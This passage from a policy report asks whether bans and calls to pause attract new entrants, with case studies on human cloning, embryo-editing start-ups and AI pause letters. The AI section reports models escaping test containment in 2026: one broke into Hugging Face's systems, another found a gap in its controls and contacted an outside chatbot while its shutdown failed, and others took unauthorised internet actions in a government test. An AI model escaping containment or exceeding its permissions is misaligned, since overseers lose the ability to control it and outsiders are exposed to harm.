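More recent warnings have not produced an obvious rush to work on the technologies either. Work aimed at making mirror bacteria has apparently stopped, and Cobb observes that excitement about gene drives has recently cooled, partly because malaria vaccines are now available. A few people may still have started work in either field without announcing it.

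## Whether bans attract new entrants, from human cloning to embryo editing

A halt might also draw people in, because if respected scientists and large companies stay away, newcomers have fewer rivals for money, staff, customers and fame. Critics of halts add that anyone willing to ignore a taboo is likely to be less careful than the people who respected it.

Good evidence that a ban drew someone in would show that they started after the ban or the call for one, gave it as a reason, ideally in private or when saying so did not benefit them, and gained something from other people's absence. Timing alone proves little, because a breakthrough often prompts both the ban and the newcomers. Evidence that someone gained is also not enough, since Genentech profited from the recombinant DNA rules although its founders had not gone into business because of them.

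### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. They had put the cell's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal agencies from funding human cloning. The White House (1997) explained that existing limits on embryo research had loopholes. Clinton also asked companies, universities and foundations for a voluntary moratorium. The biotechnology industry's association, BIO, endorsed the moratorium that month in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997).

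Most scientists gave up very little by agreeing not to clone people. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that it was hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to do so.

Many countries passed their own bans, but a US federal ban and a United Nations treaty both failed because of disagreement over therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo only to take stem cells from it. Nearly everyone wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a child. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban both kinds, but the Senate never agreed. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, while the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is incompatible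 with human dignity.

### The people who said they would clone a human

Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had once worked on embryo transfer, announced in December 1997 that he would clone a person before Congress could outlaw it. He came closer than any other cloning claimant to naming a ban as his motive, but he got the idea from Dolly, and the threat of a law only gave him a reason to hurry. He never raised the money he needed, and nothing came of the plan.

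Clonaid belonged to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created human life in a laboratory. The movement's leader founded the company within weeks of the news about Dolly. The timing fits the idea that the American funding ban attracted Clonaid, but the Raelians already had their own motive, having hoped for years that cloning would lead to eternal life. An American lawyer who wanted to clone his dead baby son paid for a laboratory in West Virginia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had claimed authority over human cloning in 1998, sent inspectors there in 2001, and the lawyer broke with Clonaid that year.

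In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised independent DNA tests but did not let the testers near the family. It later claimed several more births and never offered evidence for any of them.

In January 2001, Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor already famous for helping a woman in her sixties have a baby, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist from Kentucky, announced that they would clone children for infertile couples in an unnamed Mediterranean country. The two later fell out. Antinori said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but no child ever appeared. Zavos said in 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman who did not become pregnant, and in 2009 that he had tried with four women and eleven embryos, again without a pregnancy.

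All of them therefore started after the first restriction, and all of them gained attention. It is less clear what else they gained from the absence of serious rivals. Journalists around the world reported claims of human cloning partly because the idea was forbidden and shocking, so the taboo probably made announcements more rewarding, but it could not help with the biology. The Scottish team had needed 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. In 2003 a group under Gerald Schatten at the University of Pittsburgh reported using more than 700 rhesus monkey eggs without producing a lasting pregnancy. People had claimed human clones in 2002, but well-equipped laboratories did not clone monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018, when scientists in Shanghai got two healthy births from 21 surrogate mothers.

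Claimants also influenced legislation. Seed's announcement set off a new round of bills in Congress. Britain rushed a ban through parliament in late 2001, after a court had found a gap in the existing law and Antinori had talked of coming to use it. A correlation between claimants and bans therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

### Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang Woo-suk was a different sort of entrant, a professor at Seoul National University with a real record in animal cloning. He worked on therapeutic cloning, which South Korea permitted. In 2004 his team reported in *Science* that they had derived a stem-cell line from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that they had made eleven more, matched to individual patients. The team used more than 2,000 human eggs in this research. By January 2006 the university's investigators had concluded that the team fabricated both results, but that Hwang's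 cloned dog was genuine.

Hwang's case fits the idea of an empty field better than those of the would-be baby cloners, although the field was not empty. American scientists could not use federal money for such work, South Koreans took pride in being ahead, and their government gave Hwang generous funds and the title of "Supreme Scientist". But a private American company had been trying since before 2001, and a British team received a licence in 2004. There is also no sign that Hwang began working with human cells because Americans held back.

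Whatever his reasons for entering the field, he contributed nothing to the science he was famous for. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) became the first to make stem cells from cloned human embryos, working in the United States, which withheld public money for such research.

### The American clause on embryo editing

Human cloning attracted a handful of claimants and little money. Heritable genome editing has attracted professional investors, and so it is the harder test.

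Since December 2015, Congress has attached a clause to each year's spending law forbidding the FDA to consider any trial involving edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) calls it the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it. Because nobody in the United States may test a new treatment on people without the FDA's permission, the clause effectively bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It does not cover laboratory research. Privately funded scientists can edit embryos in a dish, as Alexander and Swetlitz explain in a Bloomberg report, *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* (2025).

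In May 2025 three organisations that represent the makers of ordinary gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy. They argued that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade, and that few patients needed the technique. They also had their own interests to protect, and when they repeated the call that November, they warned that heritable editing ventures could undermine trust in all genetic medicine (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*).

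### Which companies came first

By the end of 2025, three American companies had said, or let reporters learn, that they wanted to edit embryos. The table compares their starting dates with the date of the May 2025 call and includes one company's successor.

| Company | Started | Relation to the call | Known money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | About December 2023 | About 17 months before | Not disclosed | Closed in late 2025 |
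| Preventive | About May 2025 | Within weeks, before or after | Almost $30 million | Doing safety research |
| Manhattan Genomics | August 2025 | Three months after | Not disclosed; returned to investors | Closed at the end of 2025 |
| Origin Genomics | March 2026 | Ten months after | Not disclosed | Testing its methods on cells |

Bootstrap Bio cannot have been a response to the call. Its founders first wanted to make adults more intelligent by editing their genes. They switched when they decided that "superbabies might ironically be a faster route", as one of them wrote in a Reddit post that Alexander and Swetlitz quote.

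Preventive's founding date is less certain. Katherine Long of *The Wall Street Journal* said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* in December 2025 that it had incorporated six or seven months earlier, which puts its founding between early May and early June. The ideas behind it were older. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, had estimated in a 2024 blog post that editing an embryo might one day cost a few thousand dollars. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and later one of Preventive's investors, was promoting embryo editing on X in April 2025. In June he offered to fund a company, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, a critical account by a watchdog group.

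That leaves Manhattan Genomics and Origin, both founded by Cathy Tie. She had already helped start a company to genetically engineer pets, and for a time in 2025 she was the partner of He Jiankui, who had been imprisoned for creating gene-edited children. She is therefore very unlikely to have learned about embryo editing from the three trade bodies.

The 2015 clause is a poor explanation for the sudden appearance of the four companies, because it had been in force for eight years before the first of them began. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos at OHSU before joining a start-up, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing towards clinical use, "but suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one".

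### What the founders said

None of the founders is on record as saying they started because others had agreed to stop. Harrington told NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) that the tools had "dramatically changed" over a decade and that people had avoided the subject because it was controversial. He also argued, in a statement quoted in Piquard's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026), that treating a sick adult usually cannot undo the damage a disease has already done. Chase Denecke, Bootstrap's chief executive, wanted to make people's lives better as well as healthier.

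Tie came closest to naming a restriction. Palmgren (2025) reports in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* that Tie argued editing had become safer and more precise, and that private companies were needed because regulation and scarce funding held back university scientists. Some of those scientists agree. Paula Amato of OHSU told NPR that NIH does not usually pay for embryo research, so money from technology investors would be welcome. Amato later became an adviser to Preventive.

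This is a real effect of a halt, but the shortage came from the 1996 restriction on federal money for embryo research, not from the later ban on pregnancies or the call for a moratorium. States and donors similarly paid for stem-cell work that the federal government would not fund. The stem-cell donors stepped in within a few years, whereas the embryo-editing companies took almost three decades.

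Of the reasons given, Armstrong's most suggest an empty market. He wrote that the time was right to build "the defining company in the US", which implies that he expected no large rival. It is unclear from his post whether the lack of rivals attracted him or he merely noticed it.

### Plans to work abroad

Several of the companies looked for a way around American law. Bootstrap gave investors a plan to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, though it is unclear whether that meant editing adults or embryos. Preventive considered the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to Long. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money one could "probably get this done" abroad within 12 to 24 months. The same month, Amato estimated that the technique was three to five years from being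 ready.

Nobody is known to have carried out any of these plans. Even if someone did, the work would count as displacement in the net-delay formula only if the same people would have done it in their own country without the ban. That seems likely for Preventive, which is based in San Francisco.

Even the suspicion of an offshore arrangement could hurt a company. Manhattan's co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, said she left because of a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands, which Tie governed. Tie replied that Hysolli had known about it from the start (WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Manhattan had operated for about four months and had no substantial intellectual property. Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, promised to work only in the United States and to do only research. In the same announcement, the company said it intended to offer mitochondrial replacement,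 which replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, if the law changed. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a way around the federal prohibitions (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

### Tools, investors and politics

If the bans did not lead people to found these companies, three other changes might have. The changes overlapped, so they are hard to separate completely, but each explanation predicts something slightly different.

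Better tools made embryo editing look practical. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break, which can delete long stretches or even lose a whole chromosome. Base editing and prime editing, which date from 2016 and 2019, change the DNA without a full break. Undark cites a study of prime editing in ordinary body cells that found fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits. In 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported base editing in human embryos with no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities and few small changes, according to Scientific American. But better tools don't fully explain why companies entered the field, since the first ones did not appear around 2020, soon after prime editing was introduced, and did not include established gene-therapy firms.

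Some of the money comes from pronatalists, who think that falling birth rates threaten humanity. Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for larger families, invested in Bootstrap before the moratorium call and said they might use editing for their own embryos. Others at the Berkeley meeting wanted more intelligent children, and one organiser hoped that a cleverer generation would cope better with artificial intelligence. These motives explain why companies would enter a field with so few patients. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already choose a healthy embryo by screening. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described in Undark, found that fewer than a dozen American births a year would involve parents certain to pass a disease to every embryo. Berry showed a slide asserting that heritable modification was only for enhancement.

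Political change is the explanation that best fits the dates of the later companies. President Trump took office in January 2025 with a policy of deregulation and public support for IVF, and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told NPR that some things once unthinkable might now become possible. People at the Berkeley meeting said privately that the prohibitions might be lifted, and Manhattan campaigned to have the clause revised. Founders who reason this way are betting that the ban will end, which is almost the opposite of being attracted by it. But political change cannot explain Bootstrap or Harrington's blog post, which both came earlier.

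The tools probably made entry possible, a small group of wealthy enthusiasts paid for it, and some of them thought the time was right because of the election. The moratorium call looks more like a reaction to this activity than a cause of it. The November statement was explicitly a reaction, since it opened with the recent news about commercial efforts.

### What the ban kept away

Embryo screening, which is legal in the United States, gives a rough idea of what the same investors do without a ban. Companies can screen embryos for disease risks and even for traits such as height or predicted intelligence, although many geneticists doubt the trait predictions. Nucleus Genomics charges $9,999 and offers its service through more than 165 clinics, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Armstrong has invested in Orchid, another screening company.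 Embryo editing, which is banned, has no customers, but the comparison is imperfect because screening is technically much easier.

People in the embryo-editing business complain about the ban. Denecke said that Bootstrap had promising laboratory results but could not find enough investors. Hysolli thinks uncertainty about regulation holds investment back, and Will Harborne of the venture firm LongGame said that ethical concerns made it unwilling to invest in embryo editing for now. Leading institutions that stay out of the field also deny some tools to newcomers hoping to profit from their absence. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

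Concern about reputation keeps people as well as money out of a field. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026, a journalist said they had begun to hear from scientists who favoured looser rules on embryo editing but were mostly too timid to say so in public.

The embryo-editing startups are small by the standards of gene editing. Preventive's $30 million is about 6% of the roughly $500 million raised by Mammoth Biosciences, which Harrington co-founded earlier to edit genes in adults (Louisa Ghevaert Associates' *Preimplantation embryo gene editing*). Manhattan described its scientific team as small, and Denecke said Bootstrap's chief science officer was a contractor. By contrast, the organisations behind the moratorium call represent thousands of scientists and many of the largest companies in the field.

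The newcomers look larger when compared with embryo editing alone. Only two American university laboratories, Egli's and Mitalipov's, had worked on it by mid-2025, and one company with $30 million could plausibly outspend both. Mikhalchenko thinks a focused company could solve mosaicism, one of the main remaining problems, in a few years. Mosaicism occurs when an edit reaches some of an embryo's cells but not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they may miss the mosaicism.

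The companies have produced little so far. Neither of the two that closed had announced a scientific breakthrough, and Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes Origin as still trying to establish that its technique is safe. The notable result of 2026 came from Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. Nucleus is now paying for further research there and hopes to sell editing eventually, so the most productive newcomer may be one that hired the existing experts and earns its income from a legal product. The Columbia result also prompted a new call for restraint from the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

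The entry term in the net-delay formula is probably close to zero for embryo editing, and may well be negative after subtracting the investors, licences and scientists that the ban kept out. For human cloning, a few people entered the field and made no measurable progress.

Even so, a single careless company could produce another edited child. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's executives had privately said they had found a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research showed the technique was safe. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who opposes these companies, said in October 2026 that nobody could stop them.

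## What followed the calls to pause AI

The companies that want to edit embryos are small, and the leading gene-editing firms have kept away from them. In artificial intelligence (AI), campaigners have asked the field's leaders themselves to stop. No laboratory agreed to the best-known request, made in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI twice briefly paused part of its training after its models had broken out of test environments.

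### The 2023 letter

The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks from technology. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

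The letter requested a narrow pause that would leave most research and all existing products alone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). But OpenAI's rivals could not tell exactly when they would exceed the limit, because the letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, the FAQs referred to "larger" ones, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

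Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories to the AI letter, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did three employees of Google's laboratory DeepMind, according to The Decoder. The heads of OpenAI and DeepMind did not sign. Few of the signatories could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4, so they were mostly asking others to stop. In 1974, by contrast, Paul Berg's committee had asked biologists to put off experiments that its own members could have done.

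Fortune (2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". That May, Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention a pause.

No laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that training the largest version took more than twice as much computation as training GPT-4. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, for at least part of the six months OpenAI was not doing what the signatories most feared, but Altman presented this as the existing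 plan, not as a response to them.

Training computation is a better measure of the letter's effect than release dates. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within six months of the letter, but that was probably because OpenAI was well ahead and its rivals needed time to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no obvious break after the letter. By early 2025 the largest training runs used well over ten times as much as GPT-4.

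We would expect the steady growth in AI if the March 2023 letter calling for a pause had no effect, but a small effect in either direction is also possible. There is also no similar technology without calls for a pause to compare AI with. ChatGPT's release had already set off a race in November 2022, and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI two months later. Rapid growth after the letter is therefore poor evidence that it backfired.

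With compliance close to zero, only the entry term remains in the net-delay formula. Musk's company xAI is weak evidence that the letter drew in new entrants, because he incorporated it on 9 March, before the letter and even before GPT-4. He then signed the letter, announced xAI that July and released its first chatbot in November. Some critics suspected him of trying to hold rivals back while he caught up. There is no proof of that, but a pause would have held him back very little, since a new company could hardly have overtaken GPT-4 within six months anyway.

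### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stricter statement, which demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably". Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

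The two conditions closely resemble those that the organisers of the 2015 summit on genome editing set for edited pregnancies, and they have the same weakness, which is that nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists agree or when the public has been persuaded. It is also unclear when the prohibited work starts, because a laboratory trying to build superintelligence does so by improving ordinary models.

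No leading laboratory stopped. The next month Microsoft announced a team to build what it called humanist superintelligence. Microsoft had just renegotiated a contract with OpenAI that had restricted it from pursuing such systems alone, and this change explains the timing much better than a reaction to the statement would.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards for the dangers they posed. It dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety cites that change against it, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). In September 2026 the company still described its policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest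 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can say when it ought to slow down without promising to do so alone.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending work on the most capable models, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Under that condition, if any laboratory refused to stop, all the others would be free to continue. Few people expect the condition to be met soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary, an idea it had been raising in some form since 2023.

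The subject became more urgent in July, when an unreleased OpenAI system being tested for hacking ability broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Employees of the leading laboratories then asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. akrolsmir's copy of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, including some senior executives. The 2023 requests to stop had come mainly from outside the laboratories, but now many of the people developing AI wanted a way to slow down together.

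On 18 August OpenAI announced a halt of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Liu reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that part of the work had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. According to Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's leaders did not estimate the delay.

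The effect on the field was probably small. If OpenAI did a quarter of the world's work on the most capable models, even a complete two-week stop there would delay that work by only half a week. The new safeguards might slow OpenAI more. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the monitored work. If OpenAI monitored everything and computing power were its only bottleneck, it could do about a sixth less work with the same machines, a loss of two months over a year. The real loss must be smaller, but as with recombinant DNA, the rules that follow a halt may delay work more than the halt itself.

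Pressure grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable protest of its kind from the leading laboratories since 2023. Unlike the earlier protests, it drew public support from colleagues who had stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams.

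A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Shortly before Amodei's call, Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Siddiqui links the company's new caution to resignations, researchers' public warnings and security incidents.

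Amodei's only immediate step was to promise independent evaluators the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted limits on how fast AI may improve itself, set by agreement with other governments if possible, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

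OpenAI paused a second time after another escape. On 20 September a research model with no permission to use the internet found a gap in the controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, so the pause lasted less than two weeks. The company planned to abandon the model that had escaped and train a new one, which may take longer than the pause did.

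Liu notes that some people suspected OpenAI of using safety to explain away disappointing training results. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was. But these halts did stop some work, which the 2023 letter apparently did not. OpenAI stopped in response to its own systems' behavior and on terms it chose.

### Lawsuits for and against a slowdown

Unlike the biologists who agreed to stop in 1974, AI companies have reason to fear competition law. Amodei wanted the US government to exempt the laboratories from antitrust rules so that they could coordinate, as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Nine days after Amodei's appeal, news broke of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, possibly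 harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Even a weak case of this kind gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against a joint pause.

On 12 November four non-profit groups also sued the same four companies, along with Meta, in San Francisco. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

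Some state governments want narrower orders. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values.

If the non-profit groups won, they would get what this report calls a legislated ban, with far stronger enforcement than any open letter. It would bind only five American companies. Chinese developers could continue, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how much development moved elsewhere. Brazil's experience with soybeans also suggests that a court order may not hold for long if the government wants the technology.

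Another November document, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, does not ask for a pause, although people sometimes include it among the calls for one. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories include leaders of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up, so they could never have agreed on a pause.

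The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The criticism clearly did not stop investors, but they had little time to react to it, so the sale is weak evidence about whether such warnings deter or attract investors.

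### Whether warnings created the AI companies

The most serious claim that warnings sped AI up concerns events long before 2023. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, so Altman may have been teasing him, but independent evidence supports some of the claim.

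DeepMind's founders needed an investor who took their goal seriously. In 2010 Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, where they met one of its donors, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became an important early investor. But neither man needed a warning to take up AI. Hassabis had written AI for video games as a teenager, and Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Legg has traced his interest to a book by Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about the technology. The community around the warnings probably got DeepMind funded sooner, though how much sooner depends on whether another investor would have agreed.

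OpenAI is the strongest case because the evidence includes a private email from the time. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book of warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December. Musk's lawsuit against the company made the email public years later.

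Altman and Musk therefore entered the field partly because they believed the warnings, doubted that anyone could halt the work and distrusted the company in the lead. It is hard to know how AI would have developed without them. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it held back from the public. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and started the race that the 2023 signatories wanted to pause. OpenAI probably brought that race forward, perhaps by a year or more.

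Anthropic's founders, by contrast, were already building large models at OpenAI. They left around the end of 2020, largely over how to develop AI safely, so at first they moved existing effort to a new company rather than adding to it. They later attracted enormous investment, some of which might not otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. Caution also delayed them at least once, when they had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it.

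DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before the 2023 letter, and their founders were responding to books, essays and arguments about danger, not to calls for a pause. Nor did they enter the field because others had stepped aside, since Altman's complaint was that Google had not. This history suggests that telling ambitious people that a dangerous technology is coming and can't be stopped gives them a reason to build it themselves. A call for a halt avoids part of that message, because it implies that the technology can be stopped.

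### Regulation and public opinion

The calls may also have slowed AI by prompting governments to act. The clearest link is an April 2023 letter in which twelve members of the European Parliament, most of them working on the EU's AI law, responded to the pause letter. They rejected some of its more alarmist claims but asked the leaders of the EU and the United States to convene a world summit. Britain held such a summit in November, and 28 countries and the EU signed its declaration. The EU's law now places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

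Britain also founded an institute to test AI models for dangers. In August 2026, Liu reports, it announced that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. This was one of several incidents just before OpenAI's first pause. The letter was only one of many influences on the institute, and ChatGPT alone might have prompted governments to act. Still, the letter more plausibly contributed to a slowdown through the institute than through its request for a pause.

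Some regulation has also been reversed. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Public opinion moved in the same direction. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. By October 2025, SiliconANGLE reports, 64% of 2,000 American adults polled for the Future of Life Institute wanted work on superhuman AI banned or suspended until someone proved it safe. The letter may have contributed to the change, but millions of people first used a chatbot during the months Pew's figures cover, and the letter's effect can't be separated from that of the chatbots.

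### The catch-up argument

Some opponents of a pause accept that it would stop work for a while but expect laboratories to make up the lost time quickly afterward. During the pause, chipmakers would keep improving their products and researchers would keep having ideas. When it ended, a laboratory could use all of these advances at once to train a far stronger model than its last one. People call this unused capacity an overhang. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a smaller overhang as one reason to prefer that AGI arrive sooner. The researcher Nora Belrose used the overhang argument later that year in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

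The usual argument is that AI would return to its earlier trend after a pause but not overtake it, so the pause would neither delay AI nor speed it up overall. The danger is that the jump back to the trend would leave researchers less time to study models of each strength before the next ones arrived, and society less time to adapt.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the same budget would buy 19% more after a six-month pause and nearly six times as much after a five-year pause. But the computation used to train the largest models was doubling about every six months in the early 2020s, mostly because companies spent more. A short pause would therefore create a large overhang only if companies went on building data centres for models they were not allowed to train.

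AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then faster growth based on better inputs. Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. Jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to the old trend before stalling again.

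Optical cables and particle accelerators also grew rapidly after pauses, but technical obstacles caused those pauses. Alcohol in the United States was a promising case because Prohibition ended completely in 1933, after 13 years in which industry had improved. AI Impacts could not find comparable production costs, though Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it.

Several things might explain why examples are so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chips might improve more slowly. AI Impacts reasonably cites the recombinant DNA moratorium as a halt that left rules behind, but wrongly says it covered all recombinant DNA experiments.

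The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Most of the graphs probably contained no pause with an outside cause, so they could not have shown catch-up afterwards. Many also had no clear trend. The land speed record is a poor model for AI because few people had much money at stake in it. The evidence from biotechnology is mixed. Europe never caught up in modified crops. World research output on embryonic stem cells seems to have regained most of what it lost, but it did so while the American restriction was still in force.

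Supporters of a pause can also reply that they want limits on the laboratories when work resumes. The 2023 signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement would restrict the kind of jump predicted in the argument.

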